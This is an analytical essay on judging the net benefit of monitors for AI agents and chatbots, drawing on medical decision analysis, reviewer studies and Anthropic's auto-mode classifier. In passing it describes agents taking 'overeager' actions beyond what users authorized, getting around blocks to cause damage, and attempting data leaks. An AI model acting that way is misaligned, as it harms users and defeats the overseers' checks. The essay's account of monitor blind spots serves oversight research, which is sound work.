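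Their example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited and gives it only to patients who don't.

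Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. Before the change, 70 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive. The new policy has caused 20 additional deaths, but the model's AUROC has risen from about 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. An evaluator who looked only at the AUROC would think the model had improved.

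The proof assumes that the hospital treated either everyone or no one before the model, that the model splits patients into two groups by one yes-or-no feature, that the new policy treats only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUROC rises if the change widens the gap between the groups and falls if it narrows the gap. If the model predicts survival and treatment never reduces anyone's chance of surviving, the AUROC can't fall. The policy does harm if it withdraws a treatment that works for the group or introduces one that hurts it. These results don't depend on how accurate the model was beforehand.

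In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues with moderate treatment effects, the AUROC of a harmful policy sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They studied no real patients and left models with continuous or multiple features to future work.

Most AI monitors, unlike the hospital's model, predict a bad outcome and trigger an intervention when the risk is high. Suppose a critic flags half of an agent's runs, and 50% of the flagged runs and 10% of the others fail if no one acts on the flags. The table shows what happens once the flags trigger an intervention.

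| Intervention | Flagged runs that fail | Other runs that fail | AUROC of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 0.74 |
| Helpful | 20% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Harmful | 70% | 10% | 0.81 |

The helpful intervention makes the critic look worse, because many of the failures it predicted no longer happen. A team that judged the critic by its AUROC after deployment might remove the helpful intervention and keep the harmful one.

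Calibration is just as misleading here. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if the treatment doesn't change or has no effect where it does change. In the table, flagged runs initially fail 50% of the time. If they still fail at that rate after the intervention begins, the intervention has had no effect on average.

This problem arises when the label is the eventual outcome, such as whether the agent failed or the patient died, but not in the same way when people label the flagged action itself. A reviewer can still judge whether a blocked command would have deleted someone else's branches, so the developer can check the monitor's calibration against that label after deployment. The label doesn't show whether the agent later deleted the branches some other way.

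## When is it worth sending a flag to a human reviewer?

A developer can let a case through, block it, or escalate it to a human reviewer. The reviewer may correct the monitor's mistakes, but each review takes time, and reviewers make mistakes too.

### A reviewer who is always right

In the coding example, letting a harmful command through costs 40 hours more than blocking it, and blocking a harmless one wastes two hours. Suppose a review costs 24 minutes, counting both the reviewer's time and the agent's wait. If a false block costs 1, then a miss costs 20 and a review costs 0.2. For a command with probability *p* of being harmful, the expected costs are:

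- 20 × *p* for passing it
- 1 − *p* for blocking it
- 0.2 for escalating it, since a perfect reviewer adds no errors

Escalating is cheaper than passing when 20 × *p* is more than 0.2, which means *p* is above 1%. It is cheaper than blocking when 1 − *p* is more than 0.2, which means *p* is below 80%. In general, escalation is best when *p* lies between

review cost / miss cost and 1 − (review cost / false-block cost)

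If the only choices were to pass or block, the developer would block every command above 4.8% risk. With a perfect reviewer, they should pass commands below 1%, block those above 80% and escalate the rest. The coding monitor would then send about 1,600 of every 100,000 outputs to review, and 57 of those would be harmful. Catching those 57 saves about 2,270 hours and the reviews take about 640, for a net saving of roughly 1,600 hours. Blocking at 4.8% saves about 760.

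The range narrows as escalation takes longer. It disappears at about 1.9 hours, which is the expected loss at 4.8%, where passing and blocking are equally bad. A busy queue can cause delays that long. Suppose each review takes 12 minutes on average, with flags arriving at random and review times varying randomly. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait, including the review itself, as the review time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. The wait is 24 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, and two hours if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, which is too long for any command to be worth escalating.

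Kumar and Sahaym give their filter for retrieved documents the same three options (allow, block or escalate) and assign separate penalties to a miss, a false block and a review. Without a penalty for reviews, the best policy would be to escalate everything. They credit the three-way rule to Chow, but none of their main results use it, so they offer no evidence of how well it works in practice.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

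Now suppose the reviewer catches a share *s* of harmful commands and wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless ones. Escalating a command costs

review cost + *p* × (1 − *s*) × miss cost + (1 − *p*) × *f* × false-block cost

The table uses the same costs as before.

| Harmful commands the reviewer catches | Harmless commands the reviewer blocks | Escalation is best between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% and 80% |
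| 95% | 0% | 1.1% and 40% |
| 80% | 0% | 1.3% and 16% |
| 80% | 10% | 1.9% and 14% |
| 50% | 0% | 2% and 7.3% |
| 13.6% | 0% | never |

The upper limit falls much faster than the lower one. If the reviewer misses one harmful command in 20, the developer should block every command above 40% risk without review, because a miss does much more harm than a false block.

If a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful cases, escalating is worse than passing when the chance of harm is below about 7.4%, and worse than blocking when it is above about 4.4%. Together those ranges cover every probability, so escalating is never the best choice. At a 5% chance of harm, for example, the expected loss is 1 for passing, 0.95 for blocking and 1.06 for escalating.

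Escalation is worthwhile for at least some commands only if

*s* − *f* > review cost / expected loss where passing and blocking tie

Here the right-hand side is 0.2/0.95, or 21%. The left-hand side is the reviewer's own Youden index. A reviewer who blocked half of all commands without reading them would score zero, and consulting them would have no benefit.

Escalating commands as if the reviewer were perfect can waste more time than it saves. If the coding developer escalated everything between 1% and 80% to a reviewer who caught 13.6% of harmful commands, the reviews would take about 330 hours more than they saved. For that policy to beat blocking at a 4.8% threshold, the reviewer would have to catch about 62% of harmful commands.

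### The study of 1,053 testers

The 13.6% comes from the August 2026 study that Anthropic ran through a research vendor, with one dangerous command hidden among each paid tester's permission prompts. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the monitor in auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

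The monitor blocked 937 dangerous commands. Testers stopped 137 of these and approved the other 800. If the monitor had sent its flags to the testers instead of blocking the commands, and they had answered the same way, those 800 would have gone through. The testers might have looked harder, though, if a prompt had told them that a monitor considered the command dangerous. Asking them to check the 116 commands that the monitor allowed would have caught only 6, or about 5%.

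These participants were professional testers, not trained safety reviewers, and they were clicking through prompts during a coding task. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, which may have made them more careful. A trained reviewer reading one flagged case at a time, with an explanation of the flag, could do far better than 13.6%.

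Clicking through a prompt also takes seconds, not 24 minutes. If a review took ten seconds, even a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of harmful commands would be worth consulting when the risk of harm is between about 0.05% and 5.5%. Most of that range is below 4.8%, where the alternative is to let the command through. A quick and careless reviewer can therefore be a useful check on commands that would otherwise pass, but is a poor substitute for blocking them.

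However, that rule would produce about 19,000 prompts per 100,000 outputs from the coding monitor, and the calculation assumes that each prompt gets the same attention. The testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers' two rates come from different people, and those who got through many prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

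If the prompts themselves caused the drop, each one lowered the chance of catching a later dangerous command by about 0.24 percentage points. If there is a 10% chance that such a command will come later in the session, the lost attention adds an average of about 35 seconds of repair time, more than three times the ten seconds spent on the prompt. A developer who counts only reading time will therefore send people too many flags.

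Users can also skip review altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command.

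### Alert fatigue in medicine and security

Hospitals have had this problem for much longer, because their software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

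Clinicians above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16% of their reminders, while those below it accepted 27%. After adjusting for other differences between clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

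The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time either, so the clinicians don't seem to have simply grown tired of a familiar message. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

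A doctor may be right to dismiss a reminder, so acceptance doesn't measure accuracy. Ancker and colleagues could not judge over a million alerts one by one, so they used repeats as a rough stand-in for uninformative ones. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which overload alone doesn't explain. The findings are still a good reason to combine repeated flags. If a monitor flags the same account ten times for the same behaviour, one review of the whole history is probably better than ten separate ones.

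Removing uninformative alerts can help considerably. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. The hospital withdrew the system and introduced more selective rules, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. If the new rules kept every significant alert, the share of significant ones rose from 8% to 32%. But the rules may have dropped some significant alerts while getting clinicians to attend to more of the rest, and we can't tell how many were lost from the improvement in acceptance.

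Security analysts often face even lower precision. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on such analysts, notes that network intrusion detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. But Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, suggest that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like. That view rests partly on personal experience, but it is plausible for analysts who see the same network every day.

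Even if a reviewer stays fully attentive, a smaller share of their blocks are correct as the precision of the queue falls. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of harmful cases and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If half of the queue is harmful, 94% of the reviewer's blocks are correct. In the coding monitor's queue of 1,600 outputs, where about 3.5% are harmful, only 37% of the blocks are correct. The reviewer is equally skilled in both queues, so it would be a mistake to retrain them because of the lower figure.

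A developer can measure a reviewer's *s* and *f* by adding cases with known answers to the queue, much as Anthropic's vendor did. These cases should appear both early and late in a shift. They should be rare, because many planted harmful cases would keep reviewers more alert than real traffic does.

### When should a flag go to the police?

A reviewer who confirms a flag may also have to decide whether to tell the authorities. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes a case in which the company decided not to. In June 2025, an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. After human reviewers assessed it, OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning of violence. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which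 eight people died.

The monitor and the reviewers had both identified the account, so the dispute is mainly about the threshold for referral. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company's standard was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some believed the company should inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that lawsuits claim the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

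A referral needs a different threshold from a ban because its consequences are different. OpenAI says it has to weigh the possibility of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless contact with the police can cause. If it referred every account with at least a 1% chance of leading to an attack, it would be treating one attack that a referral could prevent as being as bad as 99 needless referrals. Many people would accept 99 needless referrals to prevent one attack, and some would accept far more.

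The harder problem is estimating the chance of an attack. We know about this account because its owner attacked, but we can't tell from that how many similar accounts belonged to people who did nothing. If only one owner attacked, the chance would have been 2% among 50 equally worrying accounts and 0.02% among 5,000.

A referral might also have changed little. Financial Express reports that local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. Evidence of violent intent might have led them to do more. The ban had a limited effect because the shooter also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

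OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary says they now allow for users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the same account today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April 2026 for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages before a referral to the police. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context, and a limited subset of cases goes on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police only if it then finds an imminent and credible risk. Each stage can remove false flags but can also miss real threats. If the automated systems flagged 80% of real threats, reviewers forwarded 80% of those, and investigators referred half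 of the threats they received, the police would hear about only 32% of real threats.

Applying the new criteria to old cases would show how many extra referrals they produce. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the minister expected OpenAI to do this, although the company didn't specifically confirm it at the time. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports that the minister's office later said OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases. Comparing the number of extra referrals with the number of those users who went on to commit violence would give a rough estimate of the exchange rate that the new criteria imply.

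The published figures don't allow that comparison. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish an earlier total, the number of arrests or charges, or the number of conversations that led to the referrals. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for greater openness instead of more reports to the police. Openness and reporting needn't conflict, since outsiders need to know how the referrals turned out to judge whether 200 is too many or too few.

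OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo writes that the company supports this claim with links to two news reports, one about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

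## How can net benefit be estimated when harm is rare and interventions hide outcomes?

The coding monitor's net benefit of +19 per 100,000 outputs comes from an invented example, so we know how many outputs are harmful and what each one would have done. A real developer has to estimate net benefit from a test set in which harmful outputs are far more common than in real use, and later from live traffic in which blocked commands never run and nobody checks the ones that pass.

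### Correcting for an enriched test set

Suppose the developer builds a test set from all 100 harmful outputs and a random 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones. At the threshold with an FPR of 5%, the monitor flags 75 of the harmful outputs and five of the harmless ones. At an exchange rate of 1/20, the net benefit in the test set is (75 − 5/20)/200, or 0.37 per output. Flagging every output appears to do better, with a net benefit of 0.475.

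But each harmless output in the test set represents 999 real ones, so the five false flags represent 4,995, which brings the net benefit back to −175 per 100,000 outputs. In general, the developer gives each test case a weight of 1 divided by its chance of entering the test set, then adds up the weights of the flagged cases instead of counting them. If the harmful and harmless cases are each a random sample, putting the TPR, the FPR and the real base rate into the net benefit formula gives the same answer.

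In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) measured the error caused by leaving out the weights. They used data on 4,377 Dutch women, 163 of whom developed breast cancer, and a model that predicts a woman's ten-year risk of the disease. They repeatedly drew test sets containing those 163 women and 163 others, and compared the results with those for the whole group.

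| | All 4,377 women | Small test sets, weighted | Small test sets, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cancers divided by predicted cancers | 1.69 | 1.68 | 18.38 |
| Concordance index (similar to AUROC) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Does the model ever beat screening everyone? | Yes | Yes | No |

The model underestimated risk by a factor of 1.7, not 18. Among all the women, it had a higher net benefit than screening everyone at thresholds between 3% and 7.5%. In the unweighted test sets, screening everyone appeared to have the highest net benefit at such low thresholds because half the women had cancer.

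The concordance index fell too, although the base rate alone doesn't affect ranking. The women without cancer weren't a random sample, because those with longer follow-up were more likely to enter the test sets. AI test sets often have a similar problem. Suppose security work makes up 2% of harmless outputs in real traffic but half of the harmless test examples, because the developer wants a hard test. The monitor wrongly flags 10% of the security work and 0.5% of everything else, so its FPR is 5.25% in the test set but only 0.69% in real traffic. If its TPR is 50%, correcting for the base rate alone gives a net benefit of −212 per 100,000 outputs. Also weighting the two kinds of harmless output by their shares of real traffic gives +16.

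Weighting doesn't work for attacks that testers invented, because those attacks had no chance of being sampled from traffic. The developer has to assume that real attacks would score about the same as the invented ones.

The real base rate may also be uncertain. Rousson and Zumbrunn suggest drawing decision curves for several plausible base rates, or choosing one threshold and plotting net benefit against the base rate. At its best threshold, the coding monitor breaks even when about one output in 2,700 is harmful. A developer who is confident that harm is more common than that can use the monitor without knowing the exact rate.

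Some studies publish the uncorrected curve. In *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, 33.8% of the patients had sepsis, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical emergency department. The researchers acknowledge that this higher prevalence inflates the net benefit. A perfect test's net benefit equals the prevalence, so it would be 0.338 in their data but only 0.05 to 0.15 in a typical emergency department.

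*Estimating the decision curve and its precision from three study designs* (Pfeiffer and Gail, 2019) finds that enriched samples can estimate net benefit about as efficiently as full data if the base rate is known. It also considers calculating net benefit from the risk scores alone, counting ten cases scored at 10% as one harmful case. This method needs no labels, but it can be seriously biased if the scores are miscalibrated.

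### How far off could the estimate be?

In the test set of 200 outputs, one more false flag would lower the estimated net benefit by 999/20, or about 50 true flags per 100,000 outputs. At the monitor's best threshold, where the FPR is 0.22%, there is an 80% chance that the monitor would flag none of the 100 harmless outputs, and the developer would then estimate an FPR of zero.

Testing the monitor on more harmless outputs makes the net benefit estimate much more precise. If the monitor flags 2 of 1,000 harmless outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%. With a TPR of 30%, the net benefit could be from −6 to +29. If it flags 22 of 10,000, the range narrows to +13 to +23.

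Harmful outputs are harder to collect. If a flag catches 30 of 100 harmful outputs, the 95% interval for its TPR is 21% to 40%, which puts the net benefit between +10 and +29 even if the developer knows the FPR exactly. Many developers have fewer than 100 real examples. Anthropic, for example, had 52 real overeager actions to test auto mode on.

A test with no errors still leaves uncertainty about the error rate. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* harmful cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This is about 5% when *q* is 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. A monitor that catches all 30 attacks in a test might therefore miss 10% of attacks in use. Likewise, a monitor that flags none of 1,000 harmless outputs could still have an FPR of 0.3%. That would produce about 300 false flags per 100,000 outputs, enough to cancel the benefit of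 15 true ones.

These intervals assume the cases are independent. If the 100 harmful outputs are ten variations on each of ten attacks, the uncertainty may be closer to that of a test with ten cases. One solution is a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole attacks, instead of single outputs, from the test data with replacement and recalculates the net benefit each time. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues similarly recommend that resampling follow the design of the original sample as closely as possible.

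A developer comparing two monitors on the same cases should calculate an interval for the difference in their net benefits. Both net benefits fall when a sample happens to contain less harm, so checking whether their separate intervals overlap can be misleading.

### Should uncertainty change the decision?

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and three co-authors (2023) argue against waiting for more data just because a model's net benefit is not statistically significant, since leaving the model unused is also a decision. If one bus gets a traveller to the station on time 70% of the time and another 67%, the traveller should take the first, even if the difference has a p-value of 0.6. The same reasoning applies to a monitor whose net benefit has an interval from −6 to +29.

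They give the example of a hypothetical study of 600 men, a quarter of whom have a dangerous prostate cancer. At a threshold of 10%, using a well-calibrated model is equivalent to sparing nine men in 100 a biopsy without missing any more cancers, but the p-value is 0.058. A study with a reasonable chance of reaching significance would need four or five times as many men at that threshold and about 12,000 at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 men would be too few. Insisting on significance would therefore keep many useful models out of clinics.

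*Pituitary volume as a permissive morphological threshold*, a study of puberty in children, shows the practice Vickers objects to. It tested whether adding pituitary volume improved a model based on clinical data. At a threshold of 30%, net benefit rose by 0.0037 (interval −0.0037 to +0.0112), and the researchers concluded that they couldn't confirm a benefit. On Vickers's view, a doctor who already has the measurement should use it at that threshold.

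Others see more use for intervals. Marsh, Janes and Pepe (*Statistical inference for net benefit measures in biomarker validation studies*, 2020) use them to help decide whether a medical test deserves a study of its effect on patients, shows no promise or needs more data. Kerr, Marsh and Janes (*The Importance of Uncertainty and Opt In vs. Opt Out*, 2019) say intervals are especially important when the current policy is to treat nobody. Most developers considering their first monitor are in that position.

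Vickers and his co-authors seem to be right about a monitor that is ready to use, as long as the calculation includes the cost of running it. But they recommend choosing the option with the highest expected net benefit, which can differ greatly from the observed net benefit when events are rare. Suppose the coding monitor catches 30% of harmful outputs and flags none of 100 harmless ones. The observed net benefit is +30 per 100,000. If the developer considered every FPR equally likely before the test, the expected FPR afterward is about 1%, and the expected net benefit is −19 per 100,000. Earlier evidence that the FPR is low would raise the expected net benefit. In *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, Cruz and Korthauer (2023) provide a method for combining earlier evidence with test results, and note that published decision curves often give only point estimates.

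Uncertainty also helps determine whether to collect more data. Suppose a monitor's net benefit has a 70% chance of being +30 true flags per 100,000 outputs and a 30% chance of being −20. The expected value is +15, so the developer should turn it on. If they could find out which is true, they would turn it off in the second case, raising the expected value to +21. The information is therefore worth up to six true flags per 100,000 outputs, so in the coding example it is worth collecting if that takes less than 240 hours of work.

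### Running the monitor silently

Net benefit depends on what would happen without the intervention, which the intervention usually hides. For example, nobody can see what the owner of a suspended account would have done next. One solution is to run the monitor silently, so that it scores live traffic and records its flags but triggers no interventions.

In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model that reads ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On held-out data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, with a TPR of 92% and an FPR of 31%. They then ran it on new patients for about five months without showing doctors the predictions. On these patients, its AUROC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney.

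The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial on different patients. Without the first trial, doctors would have received a warning about every infant.

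Silent running can also show that the developer could not have assembled the test set in real time. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models in hospital record systems, gives the example of a test set that excludes patients because of something that happened only after the prediction. However, there is no standard way to run or report a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found widely varying terms and no formal guidance.

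For the coding monitor, a silent trial on 100,000 outputs would produce 252 flags, of which reviewers would find 30 to be true. Precision would be about 12%, with an interval from roughly 8% to 17%. The whole interval is above the threshold probability of 4.8%, so reading 252 outputs would be enough to show that the monitor beats flagging nothing, if blocks work. However, the 30 harmful commands would run during the trial. Compared with turning the monitor on immediately, the developer would lose about 760 hours of other people's work, which would be much harder to justify if the harm were irreversible.

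If an older monitor is already blocking outputs, the developer can leave it on and run the new one alongside it without acting on the new one's flags. But the outputs the old monitor blocks still have no observed outcome.

### Auditing unflagged cases

The developer can estimate how much harm the monitor misses by having people check a random sample of unflagged outputs, since reviewing only the flagged ones doesn't reveal misses. If they check 2,000 of a million unflagged outputs and find two that are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, which implies about 1,000 misses.

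The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.012% to 0.36%. At the lower limit, the sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing two or more harmful outputs, and at the upper limit, only a 2.5% chance of containing two or fewer. The number of misses could therefore be anywhere from about 120 to 3,600. If reviewers had confirmed 500 true flags in the same traffic, the estimated TPR would be 33%, but it could be as low as 12% or as high as 81%. Even if the audit had found no harmful outputs, there could still be as many as about 1,500 misses.

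Reviewers' mistakes could also account for the whole finding. If they wrongly label one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, they will make about two such errors in 2,000 outputs. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

The developer can sample higher-scoring outputs more heavily. Suppose they check 1,000 of the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and find 18 harmful ones, then check 1,000 of the other 950,000 and find none. Each of the 18 represents 50 outputs, which gives an estimate of 900 misses, with an interval of about 540 to 1,400. But the low-scoring outputs could still contain up to 2,850 more, because each one checked represents 950. This kind of audit measures misses near the threshold well, but it can't rule out an attack that reliably gets low scores.

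A developer who only wants to know whether to lower the threshold needs far fewer labels. In the coding example, about 2.5% of the extra outputs flagged at an FPR of 1% are harmful, which is below the threshold probability of 4.8%. Labelling a sample of those outputs would be enough to show that flagging them isn't worthwhile.

### Randomly withholding the intervention

Silent running and audits show whether the monitor flags the right cases, but not whether the intervention helps. To measure that, the developer can let a random share of flagged cases proceed without intervention and compare their outcomes with those of the other flagged cases.

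Across a million outputs, the coding monitor raises about 2,520 flags, of which 300 are true. Letting a random 10% of flagged outputs through would allow about 30 harmful commands to run. If 27 of those caused damage, and agents got around the block and caused damage in 135 of the other 270 cases, the damage rate would be 90% without blocking and 50% with it. Blocking would then have prevented damage in 40% of cases, with an interval from about 28% to 52%. The monitor breaks even at 37%, which is inside that interval, so the developer still wouldn't know whether to keep it.

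This experiment wastes about 760 hours if every block works but about 36 hours if only 40% do, because most of the damage would then have happened anyway and the experiment also spares some users a false block. The developer doesn't know in advance which figure applies, and much of the loss falls on colleagues who never agreed to the experiment.

Some harms are too severe for developers to withhold an intervention just to observe the outcome. They should not release what looks like instructions for a biological weapon to see what the user does with them, or deliberately ignore signs that someone is suicidal. For agents, running the flagged command in an isolated copy of the environment may show what damage it would do without damaging the real one. Developers can also randomize between two acceptable interventions, such as a block and a human review.

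When the harm is limited and reversible, withholding the intervention is easiest to justify for cases that score just above the threshold. If the threshold is right, intervening and not intervening are about equally good there, so withholding loses almost no net benefit on average. *DEPLOYR* suggests regression discontinuity, which avoids withholding entirely by comparing outcomes just above the threshold with those just below it, where the cases should be similar except for the intervention. This needs a lot of traffic. Of a million coding outputs, only about 1,100 would score between 4% and 5.6%, and about 50 of those would be harmful. The comparison also provides little evidence about cases with much higher scores.

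*AI as an intervention* also recommends off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how a different policy would have performed. But if a system has blocked every case above its threshold, the records don't show what happens when it lets one through.

### An evaluation protocol

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) proposes testing medical models on past data, then silently, then in a small study with clinicians, and finally in a randomized trial. A developer could adapt that order for an AI monitor:

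1. Define what counts as a case, what counts as harmful and what a flag will trigger. Choose a plausible range of exchange rates and a threshold before seeing the results.
2. Fix the monitor and threshold, then test them on labelled cases that played no part in building either. Record how each kind of case entered the test set.
3. Calculate net benefit with the correct weights for several plausible base rates, and compare it with flagging nothing, flagging everything and any monitor already in use.
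4. Run the monitor silently on live traffic, unless the harm is too serious to let through. Review the flags and audit a random sample of unflagged cases.
5. Try the intervention on a small scale, such as the 50-task pilot for agents, and randomize it if the possible harm is limited and reversible.
6. Choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, including the cost of screening. Collect more data if the answer would be worth more than the work of getting it.
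7. Continue the audits after launch, and repeat the silent run when the monitor, the monitored model or the traffic changes substantially.

If a step reveals a fault, the developer should test the repair on new cases, as Kwong and colleagues did in their second silent trial.

### What a published report needs

Readers need only the number of cases screened and the numbers of true and false flags to calculate net benefit at their own exchange rate. For example, the coding monitor's 30 true flags and 222 false ones give +19 at an exchange rate of 1/20, but a reader who preferred 1/5 would get −14. A developer who has only an enriched test set has to report the TPR and FPR at the same threshold, along with an estimate of the real base rate.

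To judge how far to trust the result, readers also need:

- the definition of harm, the unit counted as a case and the intervention that a flag triggers
- the number of harmful and harmless cases behind each rate, and how the developer selected them
- the number of flags that people reviewed, and how often reviewers disagreed
- the number of unflagged cases in the audit, the sampling method and the number found to be harmful
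- any evidence of how often the intervention prevented harm, and what false flags cost the people affected
- the cost of screening each case

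## What do two deployed systems show?

Anthropic has published enough about auto mode's classifier for readers to estimate its net benefit. It has published much less about the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 knowing they would catch many harmless requests.

### Auto mode's two stages

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the coding agent read files and edit project files without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a two-stage classifier. In the first stage, a language model answers yes or no on whether to block the action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same record again and reasons before it decides. Auto mode denies the action only if the second answer is also yes.

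The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported a false positive rate measured on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. It also reported two miss rates, one from 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorized, and one from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

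| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false flags, but also about 11% of its true flags on overeager actions.

Anthropic doesn't give a base rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, as in the coding example, 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones. The table shows the net benefit per 100,000 actions at four exchange rates, using the miss rates for overeager actions.

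| | True flags | False flags | At 1/5 | At 1/20 | At 1/100 | At 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4 | 8,492 | −1,605 | −331 | +8 | +85 |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | +3 | +63 | +79 | +83 |

The first stage alone raises about 91 false flags for each true one, so it beats allowing everything only if the harm of a false block is less than about 1/91 of the benefit of a catch. For the full pipeline, that limit is about 1/5. The first stage alone catches 10.4 more harmful actions than the full pipeline but wrongly blocks 8,092 more harmless ones, so it is the better of the two only if the harm of a false block is less than about 1/780 of the benefit of a catch.

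The Youden index is nevertheless higher for the first stage (0.849 versus 0.826), because at this base rate it implies an exchange rate of 1/999. If the real exchange rate is 1/20, a developer who chose the first stage on that basis would get a net benefit of −331 instead of the full pipeline's +63. The index's ranking would also have reversed if the full pipeline had caught two more of the 52 overeager actions.

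The first stage's low threshold makes sense because a flag there triggers a second check. If that check delays a harmless action by five seconds and catching a harmful one saves 40 hours, a false flag at the first stage loses 1/28,800 of the time that a catch saves.

### How far to trust the error rates

The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Over that interval, the pipeline's break-even exchange rate only moves from about 1/4.4 to 1/5.7. The unknown base rate matters much more, since the pipeline would break even at about 1/48 if one action in 10,000 were harmful. 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, so the 6.6% miss rate may be an average over several runs. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure.

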